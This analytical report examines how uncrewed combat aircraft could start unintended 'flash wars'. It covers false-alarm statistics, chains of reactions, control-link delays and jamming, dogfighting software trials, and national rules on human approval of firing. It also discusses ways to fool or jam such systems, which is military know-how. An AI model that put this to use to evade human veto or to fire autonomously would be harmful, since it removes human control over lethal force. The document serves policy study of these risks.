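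Designers can greatly reduce false alarms by requiring a second sensor to agree. If it errs as rarely as the first and for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in the same second only once in a trillion checks. However, the system will also miss more real attacks. If each sensor alone detects 90 per cent of attacks at the first look, both will detect only 81 per cent.

The benefit depends almost entirely on the two sensors' errors having unrelated causes. If one in a hundred of the first sensor's errors comes from sun glint that also causes an error in the second, the fleet has a false alarm every 58 days.

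| Sensors | False alarms per side | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7 a day | 0.06% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | One in about 1,600 years | 99.8% |
| Two, sharing 1% of errors | One every 58 days | 5.5% |

The table assumes a real attack on one day in 1,000 and, for simplicity, that the sensors never miss it. The last row is roughly 10,000 times worse than the one above it, even though 99 per cent of the errors are still unrelated. Reports from several aircraft can also share errors. If all the aircraft carried the same camera and software, a low sun could trigger twenty alarms at once, which would look like overwhelming evidence of an attack. A radar and an infrared camera would probably share fewer errors than two infrared cameras, although a program that combines their data could introduce a new common fault.

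### Faster reactions or fewer mistakes

A sensor can also wait and look again, but then the warning comes later. Engineers study this problem as quickest change detection, in which a stream of noisy data changes at an unknown moment and a detector must detect the change soon without raising too many false alarms. The detector adds up the evidence and gives a warning when the total crosses a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) notes that with no limit on false alarms, the fastest rule is to announce a detection at the first frame.

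The usual measure of false alarms, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines, is the average number of observations before a detector gives a warning when nothing has changed. Call it γ. For a well-designed detector, the average delay after a real change is roughly

delay = ln γ / *I*

where *I* measures how much evidence each observation provides on average. Because of the logarithm, accuracy is cheap when the evidence is clear. If every one-second look makes an attack ten times more likely relative to no attack, the detector needs about six seconds to keep false alarms down to one in a million looks. Reducing them another thousandfold costs three more seconds.

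The critical risk determines how accurate the alarm must be. If a real attack occurs on one day in 1,000, an alarm is real one time in three only if there are no more than two false alarms in those 1,000 days. To achieve this, the error rate would have to fall 864-fold from one in a million, or about 15,600-fold for a government that wants to be 90 per cent sure. With clear evidence, the program protecting the fleet could act after about nine seconds, and the government's far more careful program after about ten.

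If the evidence is weak and each look only doubles the odds of an attack, the two delays grow to 30 and 34 seconds. A missile fired from 30 kilometres away would arrive at about the same time as the warning, before anyone had sent an order. The calculation also assumes that every look provides new evidence. If a reflection lasts for ten seconds, ten looks at it may provide little more information than one.

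In Schelling's spiral, two governments each lower their standard of evidence in response to the other, and their warning systems end up more sensitive than is good for them jointly. In his symmetrical case, if peace was better than even a victorious surprise attack, both would have been safer with no warning systems at all. Agreeing on lower sensitivity would be hard because neither could see the other's setting, which depends largely on instructions about how long to wait and how sure to be. In an uninhabited fleet, those instructions would be written into secret software.

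Too much caution can also weaken deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga et al., 2020) models a defender who may not know who attacked. In the model, fewer false alarms strengthened deterrence, but demanding too much certainty about the attacker's identity could weaken it, presumably because an attacker could expect to escape retaliation. This problem matters more when several states fly aircraft in the same area than when two known fleets face each other.

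### When one reaction leads to another

A false alarm can also start a feedback loop. Let *m* be the average number of further reactions that each reaction provokes. A single alarm then produces on average 1 + *m* + *m*² + ... reactions. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If *m* is below 1, the sum is

1 / (1 − *m*)

The average chain has two reactions when *m* is 0.5, ten when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99, so a small increase in *m* matters far more when *m* is close to 1. Above 1, the chain may never end by itself. If the number of further reactions follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, about 31 per cent of chains continue without limit when *m* is 1.2, and about 58 per cent when it is 1.5. Real chains would stop when the aircraft ran out of missiles, but by then the two fleets would have fired all 80.

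The two sides may react at different rates. Suppose each action by A provokes an average of 1.8 reactions from B, while each action by B provokes only 0.5 from A. The chain stays finite because the product, 0.9, is below 1, but a single action by A still leads to an average of 28 actions in all. If A alone halves its rate of reaction from 0.5 to 0.25, the total drops to about five. One side can therefore shorten the chain without the other's agreement. The spiral in Schelling's model of two warning systems depends on the same kind of product.

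Distance reduces *m* by leaving fewer aircraft in a position to react. If 20 opposing aircraft can see a manoeuvre, each has a 10 per cent chance of taking it as hostile, and 60 per cent of those that do are free to respond at once, *m* is 20 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 1.2. Moving the patrols apart until only 10 aircraft can see the manoeuvre halves *m* to 0.6, so the average chain has 2.5 reactions.

A pause has the same effect if the aircraft use it to look again and half of them then do not respond. If they wait ten seconds and respond anyway, *m* stays at 1.2, but the chain runs more slowly. Ten reactions two seconds apart take 20 seconds. With a ten-second pause before each one, they take two minutes, which may give an operator enough time to intervene despite the control delay.

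Most reactions would be turns or changes of radar mode, not shots. Suppose the two fleets together have 3.5 false alarms a day, as before, and one reaction in 1,000 is a missile launch. With the same sensors, somebody would fire by mistake about once every 29 days if *m* is 0.9, and about once every five months if *m* is 0.5.

Treating *m* as constant simplifies the calculation. During a fight, it would fall as aircraft were lost or ran out of missiles, and rise sharply when aircraft detected real missiles. Reactions would also overlap and share causes, so a few chains could be much longer than one would expect from the average.

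### Unequal fleets, other states, bluff and learning

If one fleet is made smaller, the stronger side has the greater incentive to strike first, if the cost of war is ignored. Suppose side A keeps its 20 aircraft and side B has only ten, with the same missiles and no war cost. If A strikes first, it destroys nearly all of B's aircraft and loses fewer than one of its own on average. If A waits and B strikes first, A loses ten. A's critical risk is therefore only about 6 per cent, while B's is 80 per cent because B loses most of its fleet whether it strikes first or not. With a war cost *C* of 85, A's critical risk returns to 90 per cent.

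Mutual uncertainty complicates this result. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) models states that have both predatory and preemptive reasons to attack and cannot be sure how the other side judges the situation. In the model, larger weapon stocks could make peace either easier or harder to maintain, and unequal strength could sometimes help preserve it. The weaker side may also prefer a gamble. Armstrong concluded that an inferior navy should look for battles with unusually uncertain results, while a superior one should seek predictable conditions.

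All the calculations so far involve two sides, but a third state might join in or secretly help one of them. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies this possibility for abstract agents that try to survive. In one example, an agent does better by striking a known aggressor if nobody else acts. Over a short period, striking remains the better choice whatever the agent believes about unseen agents only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. Over 200 further steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above these limits, striking may still be right, but that depends on what the unseen agents would do. A fleet commander usually knows more about the neighbours than Dam's agents do, so the result is best taken as a warning against planning for only one opponent.

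The formulas also leave out bluffing. They treat the chance of an enemy attack as something to estimate, but a government may want its opponent to overestimate that chance. It could send aircraft towards the border as if to attack, hoping to win a concession and then turn them back. Schelling described how a state can put pressure on an opponent by creating a shared risk of war that neither fully controls. If the opponent's automated fleet has a critical risk of one third, a bluff that raises the estimated chance of attack above that level would trigger a real attack.

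Politics would also affect how people used the results. A minister who had promised never to lose another aircraft might act as if *C* were zero, and one facing angry allies might refuse to fire however high the probability. These choices could change overnight, while the software still used values entered months earlier.

At 1.7 false alarms a day, a month-long crisis would produce about 50 on each side. Operators would probably begin to ignore them, and engineers would raise the programs' alarm threshold. These changes would make a mistaken launch less likely, but an attacker could exploit them by flying the same mock attack every night for three weeks, until the other side came to see the pattern as harmless, and then using it for a real attack.

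## Measured delays between an aircraft and its human controller

A person can stop a mistaken shot, or authorise a necessary one, only if the order reaches the aircraft in time. Control delay is the total time taken by several steps, many of which engineers have measured separately. The public figures come mainly from small civilian drones and older American aircraft such as the Reaper, because air forces publish little about their newest jets.

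### From the camera to the screen

Some of the delay arises before any signal leaves the aircraft. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may need up to 33 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to record an event. The aircraft then compresses and sends the picture, and the control station decodes and displays it. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023), a survey of drone video, calls the total time from lens to screen the glass-to-glass delay. Sharper video takes longer to prepare, so an operator who wants to see whether a distant jet carries missiles has to accept an older picture.

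*AirSwarm* (2025) measured communication delays between a small hovering drone and the computer controlling it from ten metres away. Commands took about 26 milliseconds to reach the drone, and video took about 175 milliseconds to reach the computer. Radio waves cross ten metres in about 33 billionths of a second, so distance added almost nothing to either delay. Most of the video delay came from compression and the limited capacity of the Wi-Fi link.

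For *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone using a commercial 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway. On average, video took 78 milliseconds on the Turkish network, and a command and its acknowledgement took 98. The Norwegian averages were 43 and 68 milliseconds. Receiving a picture and answering it with a command therefore takes between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds on average, though about one command in twenty on the Turkish network took 150 milliseconds or more by itself. A military link also has to encrypt its signals and resist jamming, which probably makes it slower.

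### By satellite or from a nearby fighter

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator and appears to stand still in the sky. Radio waves travel at 299,792 kilometres per second, so one leg between the ground and the satellite takes

35,786 / 299,792 = 0.119 seconds

The picture travels from the aircraft up to a satellite and down to the operator, and the command returns the same way. These four legs take 0.48 seconds even with electronics that add no delay and a satellite directly overhead. From most places the path is somewhat longer. *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* (Barua, 2026), a preprint that compiles earlier figures, puts the round trip at 0.54 to 0.75 seconds, including processing.

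Delays in actual operations have been longer. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* says data takes about one second to travel from the United States to a drone over Yemen. SatNews (2009) reported a two-second delay for Reapers under satellite control, which agrees with CorpWatch's figure if the two seconds cover both directions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a squadron commander put the delay at six seconds for the older Predator, but that is at least three times any other figure and may include more than the link. Travel at the speed of light accounts for only about half a second of a two-second loop, so ground networks, encryption and video compression presumably take most of the rest. Engineers could still shorten those delays.

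Satellites in low orbit shorten the signal's path. Barua gives their round-trip delay as 25 to 140 milliseconds, although it can jump when the connection passes from one fast-moving satellite to the next. General Atomics flew a Reaper using such a link in December 2022, and SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reported the manufacturer's claim that this significantly reduced delay.

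If the controller sits in a crewed fighter 30 kilometres away, radio waves make the return trip in 0.2 milliseconds, and electronics account for nearly all the delay. The American test with an F-22 and a YFQ-44A, which ExecutiveGov dates to October 2026, used this arrangement. But the fighter has to stay fairly close, because direct radio needs a clear line between the two antennas. CorpWatch gives a limit of about 170 miles (270 kilometres) for the ground stations that launch American drones. The pilot may also have to defend the fighter just when the uncrewed aircraft needs a decision.

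### What delay does to a pilot

For years the US Air Force did not let distant crews control takeoffs or landings over a satellite link. McCann, in *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, described how a local crew launched the aircraft by direct radio, handed it to a crew in the United States and took it back for the landing. To avoid the problem of satellite delay, the Air Force was by 2023 introducing an autopilot that handles the Reaper's takeoff and landing while a distant crew supervises (Munguia, 2023, in *SLR*).

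A dogfight demands far more precise flying. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, put 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator and added delays of up to 1.25 seconds between their controls and the aircraft. Each pilot fought a computer opponent 12 times, six from a fast head-on start and six from a slow side-by-side start. The score depended only on position. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and one directly in front of it scored −1.

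A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds the average score fell by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones, which Thirtyacre considered enough to turn an even fight into a probable defeat. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots struggled to control the aircraft and often hit the ground. These results suggest that a pilot could still fight at a disadvantage over a good geostationary link, but not over a link with a two-second delay.

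Thirtyacre gave his pilots an aircraft that could turn much harder than the opponent's, and some pilots kept the advantage even with the longest delay. His experiment left out missiles and tested only manual flying. An aircraft that steers itself and waits only for permission to fire avoids most of the problem, because late permission does not make it overshoot a turn.

### How long a person needs to decide

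According to Barua, a trained drone pilot takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to perceive something and act. This is a practised reaction by someone who already knows what to do. Judging whether a flash near the border is a missile, and whether to shoot back, takes much longer, and there seem to be no published measurements of how long for these aircraft. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, argues that people need time for complex evaluation if they are to do more than confirm what a machine suggests.

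A plausible guess is that an attentive operator with a clear display takes ten seconds to decide. That is at least 13 times the delay of a good geostationary link and five times that of a slow one. Replacing the slow link with direct radio would cut the total delay from about 12 seconds to 10. Cutting it to two seconds would require taking away most of the operator's time to think.

| Step | Time | Basis |
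|---|---|---|
| Recording a picture | Up to 0.03 s | Camera at 30 pictures a second |
| Encoding, short radio hop, decoding and display | 0.04–0.18 s | Mehmood and colleagues; *AirSwarm* |
| Geostationary link, both ways | 0.54–0.75 s; about 2 s in older reports | Barua; SatNews |
| Return command by short radio link | About 0.03 s | *AirSwarm* |
| Practised human reaction | 0.2–0.3 s | Barua |
| Judging an unclear warning | 10 s | Assumption |
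| Releasing the missile | 1 s | Assumption |

### How much time the missile leaves

*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025), a simulation study, assumed constant missile speeds of 800 to 1,400 metres per second. The table below uses an average of 1,000 metres per second. The table also allows two seconds for detecting the launch, one second for releasing a missile in reply, and either 0.2 seconds for a link to a nearby fighter or two seconds for a slow satellite link. The remaining time is available for human judgement.

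| Launch distance | Flight time at 800–1,400 m/s | Flight time at 1,000 m/s | Left with nearby fighter | Left with slow satellite link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 4–6 s | 5 s | 1.8 s | None |
| 20 km | 14–25 s | 20 s | 17 s | 15 s |
| 80 km | 57–100 s | 80 s | 77 s | 75 s |

At 5 kilometres nobody has time to judge anything. At 20 kilometres an operator who has been watching closely can approve or refuse a shot but has almost no time to consult anyone else. At 80 kilometres the operator has more than a minute to check another sensor and speak to a superior. The same type of missile can be used at very different ranges. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes the AIM-120 as suitable both within and beyond visual range.

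For two fleets 30 kilometres apart, the same calculation leaves the operator 25 seconds to respond by satellite and nearly 27 from a nearby fighter. The claim that a person would always respond too late is therefore too strong at that distance, if the aircraft detects the launch at once and the operator has only one alarm to deal with.

Both conditions could easily fail. A missile that switches on its radar only near the end of its flight gives little warning before then. The simulation study starts with the missile 5 to 15 kilometres away, which leaves 4 to 19 seconds at the speeds the study assumes, however far the missile has already flown. Earlier detection could give the operator much more time than a faster link would. If a low sun set off alarms on twenty aircraft at once, a single operator with 25 seconds would have little more than one second for each.

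Real flight times also depend on how the target moves. An aircraft flying towards the missile at 300 metres per second shortens a 20-second flight to about 15 seconds. Flying away at the same speed lengthens it to about 29 seconds and may let the aircraft escape. *PoKER* (2026), a study of missile effectiveness, therefore distinguishes the maximum range against a passive target from the shorter range at which a missile can still hit a target that is trying hard to evade it. Missiles also slow down once their motors burn out, so the flight times given for 80 kilometres are probably too short.

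During these seconds the aircraft can start to evade without permission, so only the decision to shoot has to wait.

A person on the loop has a tighter deadline, because the order to stop has to arrive before the software fires. If the software fires one second after an alarm, a good geostationary link takes at least 0.54 seconds and a practised reaction another 0.2, which leaves at most about a quarter of a second for thought. Over a two-second link, the order arrives after the missile has launched. An operator on that link could switch off the automatic mode before a crisis gets dangerous but could not veto an individual shot.

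### Jamming and radio silence

An opponent can jam a control link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Sauer notes that an opponent may also capture the link or use its transmissions to find the aircraft. To keep the aircraft hidden, a commander may deliberately cut the link by ordering radio silence. When the link is jammed or cut, the control delay becomes unlimited, and the aircraft needs a prewritten rule for whether to return to base, wait or fire.

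In 2024 Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, said that the service's new uncrewed aircraft would by default return to base if they lost communications. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with early 2023, when senior leaders wanted the aircraft to operate far more independently. The rule is cautious, but it lets an opponent force a patrol to return to base by jamming alone. A commander who expects such jamming has a reason to drop the rule in a crisis.

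An aircraft that loses its link can circle until the link returns or its fuel runs low. This suits a short interruption, but the aircraft stays exposed while it waits, and its opponents cannot tell that it has lost contact with its controller.

A rule that lets an aircraft fire whenever it loses the link to its controller would be reckless, because a failed antenna can look much like jamming. Commanders might more plausibly require the aircraft to detect an attack as well, but this would add little certainty, because an opponent's jammer could both block the link and confuse the radar into showing an attack.

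Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. With a limit of half a second, an ordinary satellite delay could trigger the rule, but with 30 seconds, a missile fired from 30 kilometres away could arrive before the rule takes effect.

A nearby fighter's signal is stronger and harder to jam, but Browne and colleagues point out that the fighter also becomes an attractive target. Destroying it could disable every uncrewed aircraft under its control. In a crisis, this gives an opponent a reason to aim its first missile at the only crewed aircraft in the group.

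### Trials of air combat software

Software that can fight alone is an alternative when people are too slow or the link fails. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight companies to enter dogfighting programs in a knockout tournament called the AlphaDogfight Trials. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the trials as a feasibility study for a larger programme. One program then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Browne and colleagues object that the program, unlike the pilot, had perfect information about both aircraft, including the opponent's position, speed and direction at every moment.

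DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16. Kendall flew in it in May 2024 and said the software had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. An Air Force press release said nobody on board had touched the controls during the flight. Browne and colleagues found this was untrue, and the Air Force corrected the release after they asked about it. The software had flown only limited parts of the flight and could not take off, set up the dogfight or land on its own. The opposing aircraft also sent it an uninterrupted stream of accurate data about itself.

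The flights nevertheless moved the software from a simulator into a real jet, and one team prepared a new type of algorithm for live flight within six months. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports this progress but notes that the X-62A still flew without real-world sensors, jamming or uncooperative opponents. Two further American programmes were to work on these gaps. AIR would study fights between several aircraft with incomplete information, and VENOM would use F-16s with ordinary operational equipment.

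The tests of 2025 and 2026 focused more on weapons, as in the Turkish and American missile shots, and teamwork, as in the F-22 test. ExecutiveGov's account of the F-22 test gives no response times and no comparison with a human wingman. The tests show that the software can carry out more of the steps between an order and a shot, but they provide little evidence of how well it would fight an enemy trying to deceive it.

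One-on-one trials also leave out the decision that matters most for crisis instability. Two patrols in a crisis have to work out whether a fight has begun, but both sides in a dogfight trial already know that it has. A program could win every dogfight and still mistake a turning patrol for an attack. Trials between two aircraft also don't show how twenty would react to one another's alarms.

### The sceptics' case

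Browne and colleagues, four US Air Force officers with test-flying and combat experience, doubt that software will soon be able to do a fighter pilot's job. Sensor displays in combat may show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. Experienced pilots can recognise when they do not understand the situation and look for more information. The officers argue that no one has shown that software can do this reliably.

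They also see no way to collect enough training data. American pilots had last shot down crewed fighters in 1999 and 2017, and simulated fights contain only what their designers thought to include. Even small changes can make a program fail. In a 2021 study they cite, the accuracy of software for detecting breast cancer fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to another hospital. Opponents can also cause such failures on purpose. Amateurs beat a "superhuman" program for the board game Go in more than 97 per cent of games by exploiting its blind spots, and researchers caused software for recognising vehicles in radar images to misclassify them up to 64 per cent of the time.

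The officers go further and call these problems close to insurmountable. They rely heavily on the disappointments of self-driving cars, but Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Sauer also noted in 2016 that autonomy was advancing fastest in the air and under water because those environments are less cluttered than land. But no car has to cope with another driver jamming its sensors and trying to destroy it, so the sceptics' point about deception is stronger than their point about clutter.

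If air forces accept this argument, they will keep people in control and the danger of a flash war will shrink. If they field the software anyway, its weaknesses will make false alarms more likely. Browne and colleagues warn that when programs are fooled, they often give wrong answers with high confidence scores. A rule that allows firing only at 90 per cent certainty offers little protection if a program assigns 95 per cent certainty to an attack that is not happening.

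## Who may authorise firing: official rules and field practice

In the example of two fleets 30 kilometres apart, an operator has 25 seconds to judge an alarm, but can use that time only if the rules leave the decision to a person. Governments can delegate that decision gradually. They rarely publish the orders for a particular patrol, so the evidence comes from general policies, officials' statements and what armed forces do in current wars.

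### The ladder of delegation

Suppose an officer on the ground supervises four uninhabited jets near a border. The table lists the permissions the officer's superiors could give the software, from narrowest to widest.

| Permission | What people decide | What the officer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Every missile launch | Any launch, by withholding approval |
| Approval of a target group | Which enemy aircraft to attack, while software picks the order and the moment | The whole attack beforehand, and later launches if the link works |
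| Defended zone with a veto | The borders of the zone and what counts as an intruder | A launch, if the veto arrives in time |
| Self-defence without asking | Which signs of attack permit fire | The permission itself, before an alarm, but hardly ever a single launch |
| Free fire in an area and period | The area, the hours and the types of target | Further attacks if a recall order gets through, otherwise nothing until the period ends |

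An officer who approves each shot or each target group is "in the loop", and one who can veto shots in a defended zone is "on the loop". Under the two widest permissions, the officer may still be watching but usually learns of a launch after it has happened.

Approving an attack on a group is less strict than approving each shot, because the group can change after the approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation. Aircraft scatter much faster. Two minutes after an officer approves an attack on four jets, each of them may be 30 kilometres away and other jets may have joined them, so the software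 has to identify which aircraft the officer approved as targets.

Of the five permissions, self-defence is the most likely to start a feedback loop, because the opponent's behaviour triggers it. A government might grant it in peacetime with little debate because it looks modest, whereas a government that orders free fire has more or less decided to fight.

Under the standing rules of engagement the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, American commanders must defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means the threat of imminent force. A pilot may therefore fire in self-defence before the opponent does. Software following the same rule would have to infer intent from a turn or a change of radar mode, but an aircraft on an innocent patrol can do both.

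### American rules

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 edition that came from a working group led by the analyst Scharre (2023, in *Noteworthy*), who later warned of flash wars.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Designers must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. A separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Even a weapon that fires freely could comply, provided it keeps to the area and period the commander intended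 and otherwise stops or requests new instructions.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before it enters service. This includes weapons that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Altmann and Sauer worried that one software setting might turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one. The review partly addresses this concern, because officials would have to approve the autonomous mode years before a crisis. However, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, which a crisis would easily create. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit the use of waivers. Congress has since passed a section on notification of waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

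For two uninhabited fleets, the exemptions from senior review matter more than the review itself. The 2023 revision set no major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported, and it added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The exemption lets an operator-supervised weapon select and attack "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) without any senior review. Unlike the equivalent exemption for crewed platforms, it is not limited to local defence against attacks that leave very little time to respond or threaten to overwhelm the defenders.

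An American jet could therefore carry software that shoots down an enemy drone to protect other drones, without the senior officials ever having to consider it. An uncrewed fighter is surely a materiel target, though it is debatable whether a crewed one is. The exemption is thus widest when both fleets are uninhabited, the case that worries Altmann. Even under the exemption, engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and operators must follow their rules of engagement.

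The US Air Force says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from its new jets, which is much stricter than the directive requires. But this is one service's policy for aircraft that have barely left testing, and the directive would let the service relax it.

If an uncrewed aircraft lost its communications link, the first edition from the Department of Defense (2012) barred its semi-autonomous weapons from attacking targets that no operator had selected. The current definition has much the same effect, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. An air force that wants its jets to choose new targets under jamming has to treat them as autonomous weapons or rely on an exemption.

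### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the department met the early September deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not specify who must approve a shot. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

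The armed forces had already revised their targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ladder, that is a move from human approval to a human veto. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

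The official's assurance is true only if "AI" excludes older software. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that since the 1980s, the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's shipboard guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

Congress may impose tighter rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft under which autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes for manual control. The department would also have to record near misses. An aircraft with permission to fire after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of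 the technology, and the administration wanted to cut by two thirds the budget of the office that would test the weapons.

Written principles also have less effect if weapon builders do not apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to support many conclusions about combat aircraft. The pace will probably increase anyway, as Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent,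 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### Britain, China and Russia

In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". By June 2026 British officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The article also reported that other NATO countries were having similar debates.

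The government that took office that summer has increased Britain's commitment to the technology. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an agreement that lets Britain train its military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a plan to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They want testing to be mandatory as this spending goes ahead.

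China says it favours a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, it listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once started, that they kill regardless of circumstances, and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. No air force would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it. The ban would not cover a jet with permission to fire freely for two hours over a stretch of sea. In 2022 China added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. An aircraft that kept fighting after an opponent jammed its link would not qualify, unless Chinese officials counted a time limit as a form of control.

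Russia argues that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, with direct control as only one option. This position is compatible with every permission in the table.

None of these four states has a general policy that clearly forbids an aircraft from returning fire on its own, so the US Air Force's statement about its new jets is unusually strict.

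### Jamming and practice in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies jam radio links so heavily that drone pilots often lose the video feed in the last seconds of an attack. Designers have responded by having onboard software finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after the signal fails. Ukraine used a version of this in June 2025, when small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups, while each drone could adjust its path after losing contact and use computer vision to identify and rank targets. The operators were closer to approving a group of targets than to approving each shot.

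Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, which Cole and Wilkinson describe as reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Such systems remain rare. Ukrainian drones mostly use autonomy for the final approach, for navigating through jamming or for avoiding collisions, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

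The same article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. During a mass raid, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than an occasional error would. Octopus corresponds to the defended zone in the table, because people set the rules beforehand and supervise.

It also warns that approval can become a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, and tired analysts may confirm suggestions they cannot properly check. A large army could provide enough staff to check that many, since ten minutes per target adds up to 2,000 hours, or 50 people working a 40-hour week. Proper checking becomes difficult when targets appear in bursts and move away before anyone can spend ten minutes on them, and both problems would be worse in air combat.

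One-way drones are still a poor model for combat aircraft in a crisis. Ukraine and Russia are already at war, so nobody using these drones has to judge whether a war has started. A one-way drone also cannot be reused, so an operator who loses contact with it gains little by calling off the attack. An uninhabited jet can turn back if it loses contact, and Kendall announced in 2024 that American ones would do so by default. Most drones in Ukraine also hit vehicles, trenches or buildings that cannot return fire within seconds.

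Octopus comes closer because it fights in the air. But it targets crewless drones already on their way to attack, usually over Ukrainian territory. If it mistakes a bird for a drone, Ukraine loses an interceptor and Russia has no reason to respond. A jet that made a similar mistake on a border patrol might fire at aircraft that could fire back. The war in Ukraine shows that jamming can push armed forces to automate the last part of an attack within a few years. It provides much less evidence that they would let software decide whether to begin an attack.

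### The fear of being the slower side

Two rival air forces may both prefer to require human approval before firing and still end up letting software fire. Suppose each side gets 4 points if both require approval, 3 if only it lets software fire, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. A side that expects its rival to let software fire then does better by doing the same, because it gets 2 points instead of 0.

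| | B requires approval | B lets software fire |
|---|---|---|
| A requires approval | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A lets software fire | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B requiring approval. Requiring approval is then worth 4*p* to A, and letting software fire is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should require approval only if *p* is at least two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival requires approval would delegate, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

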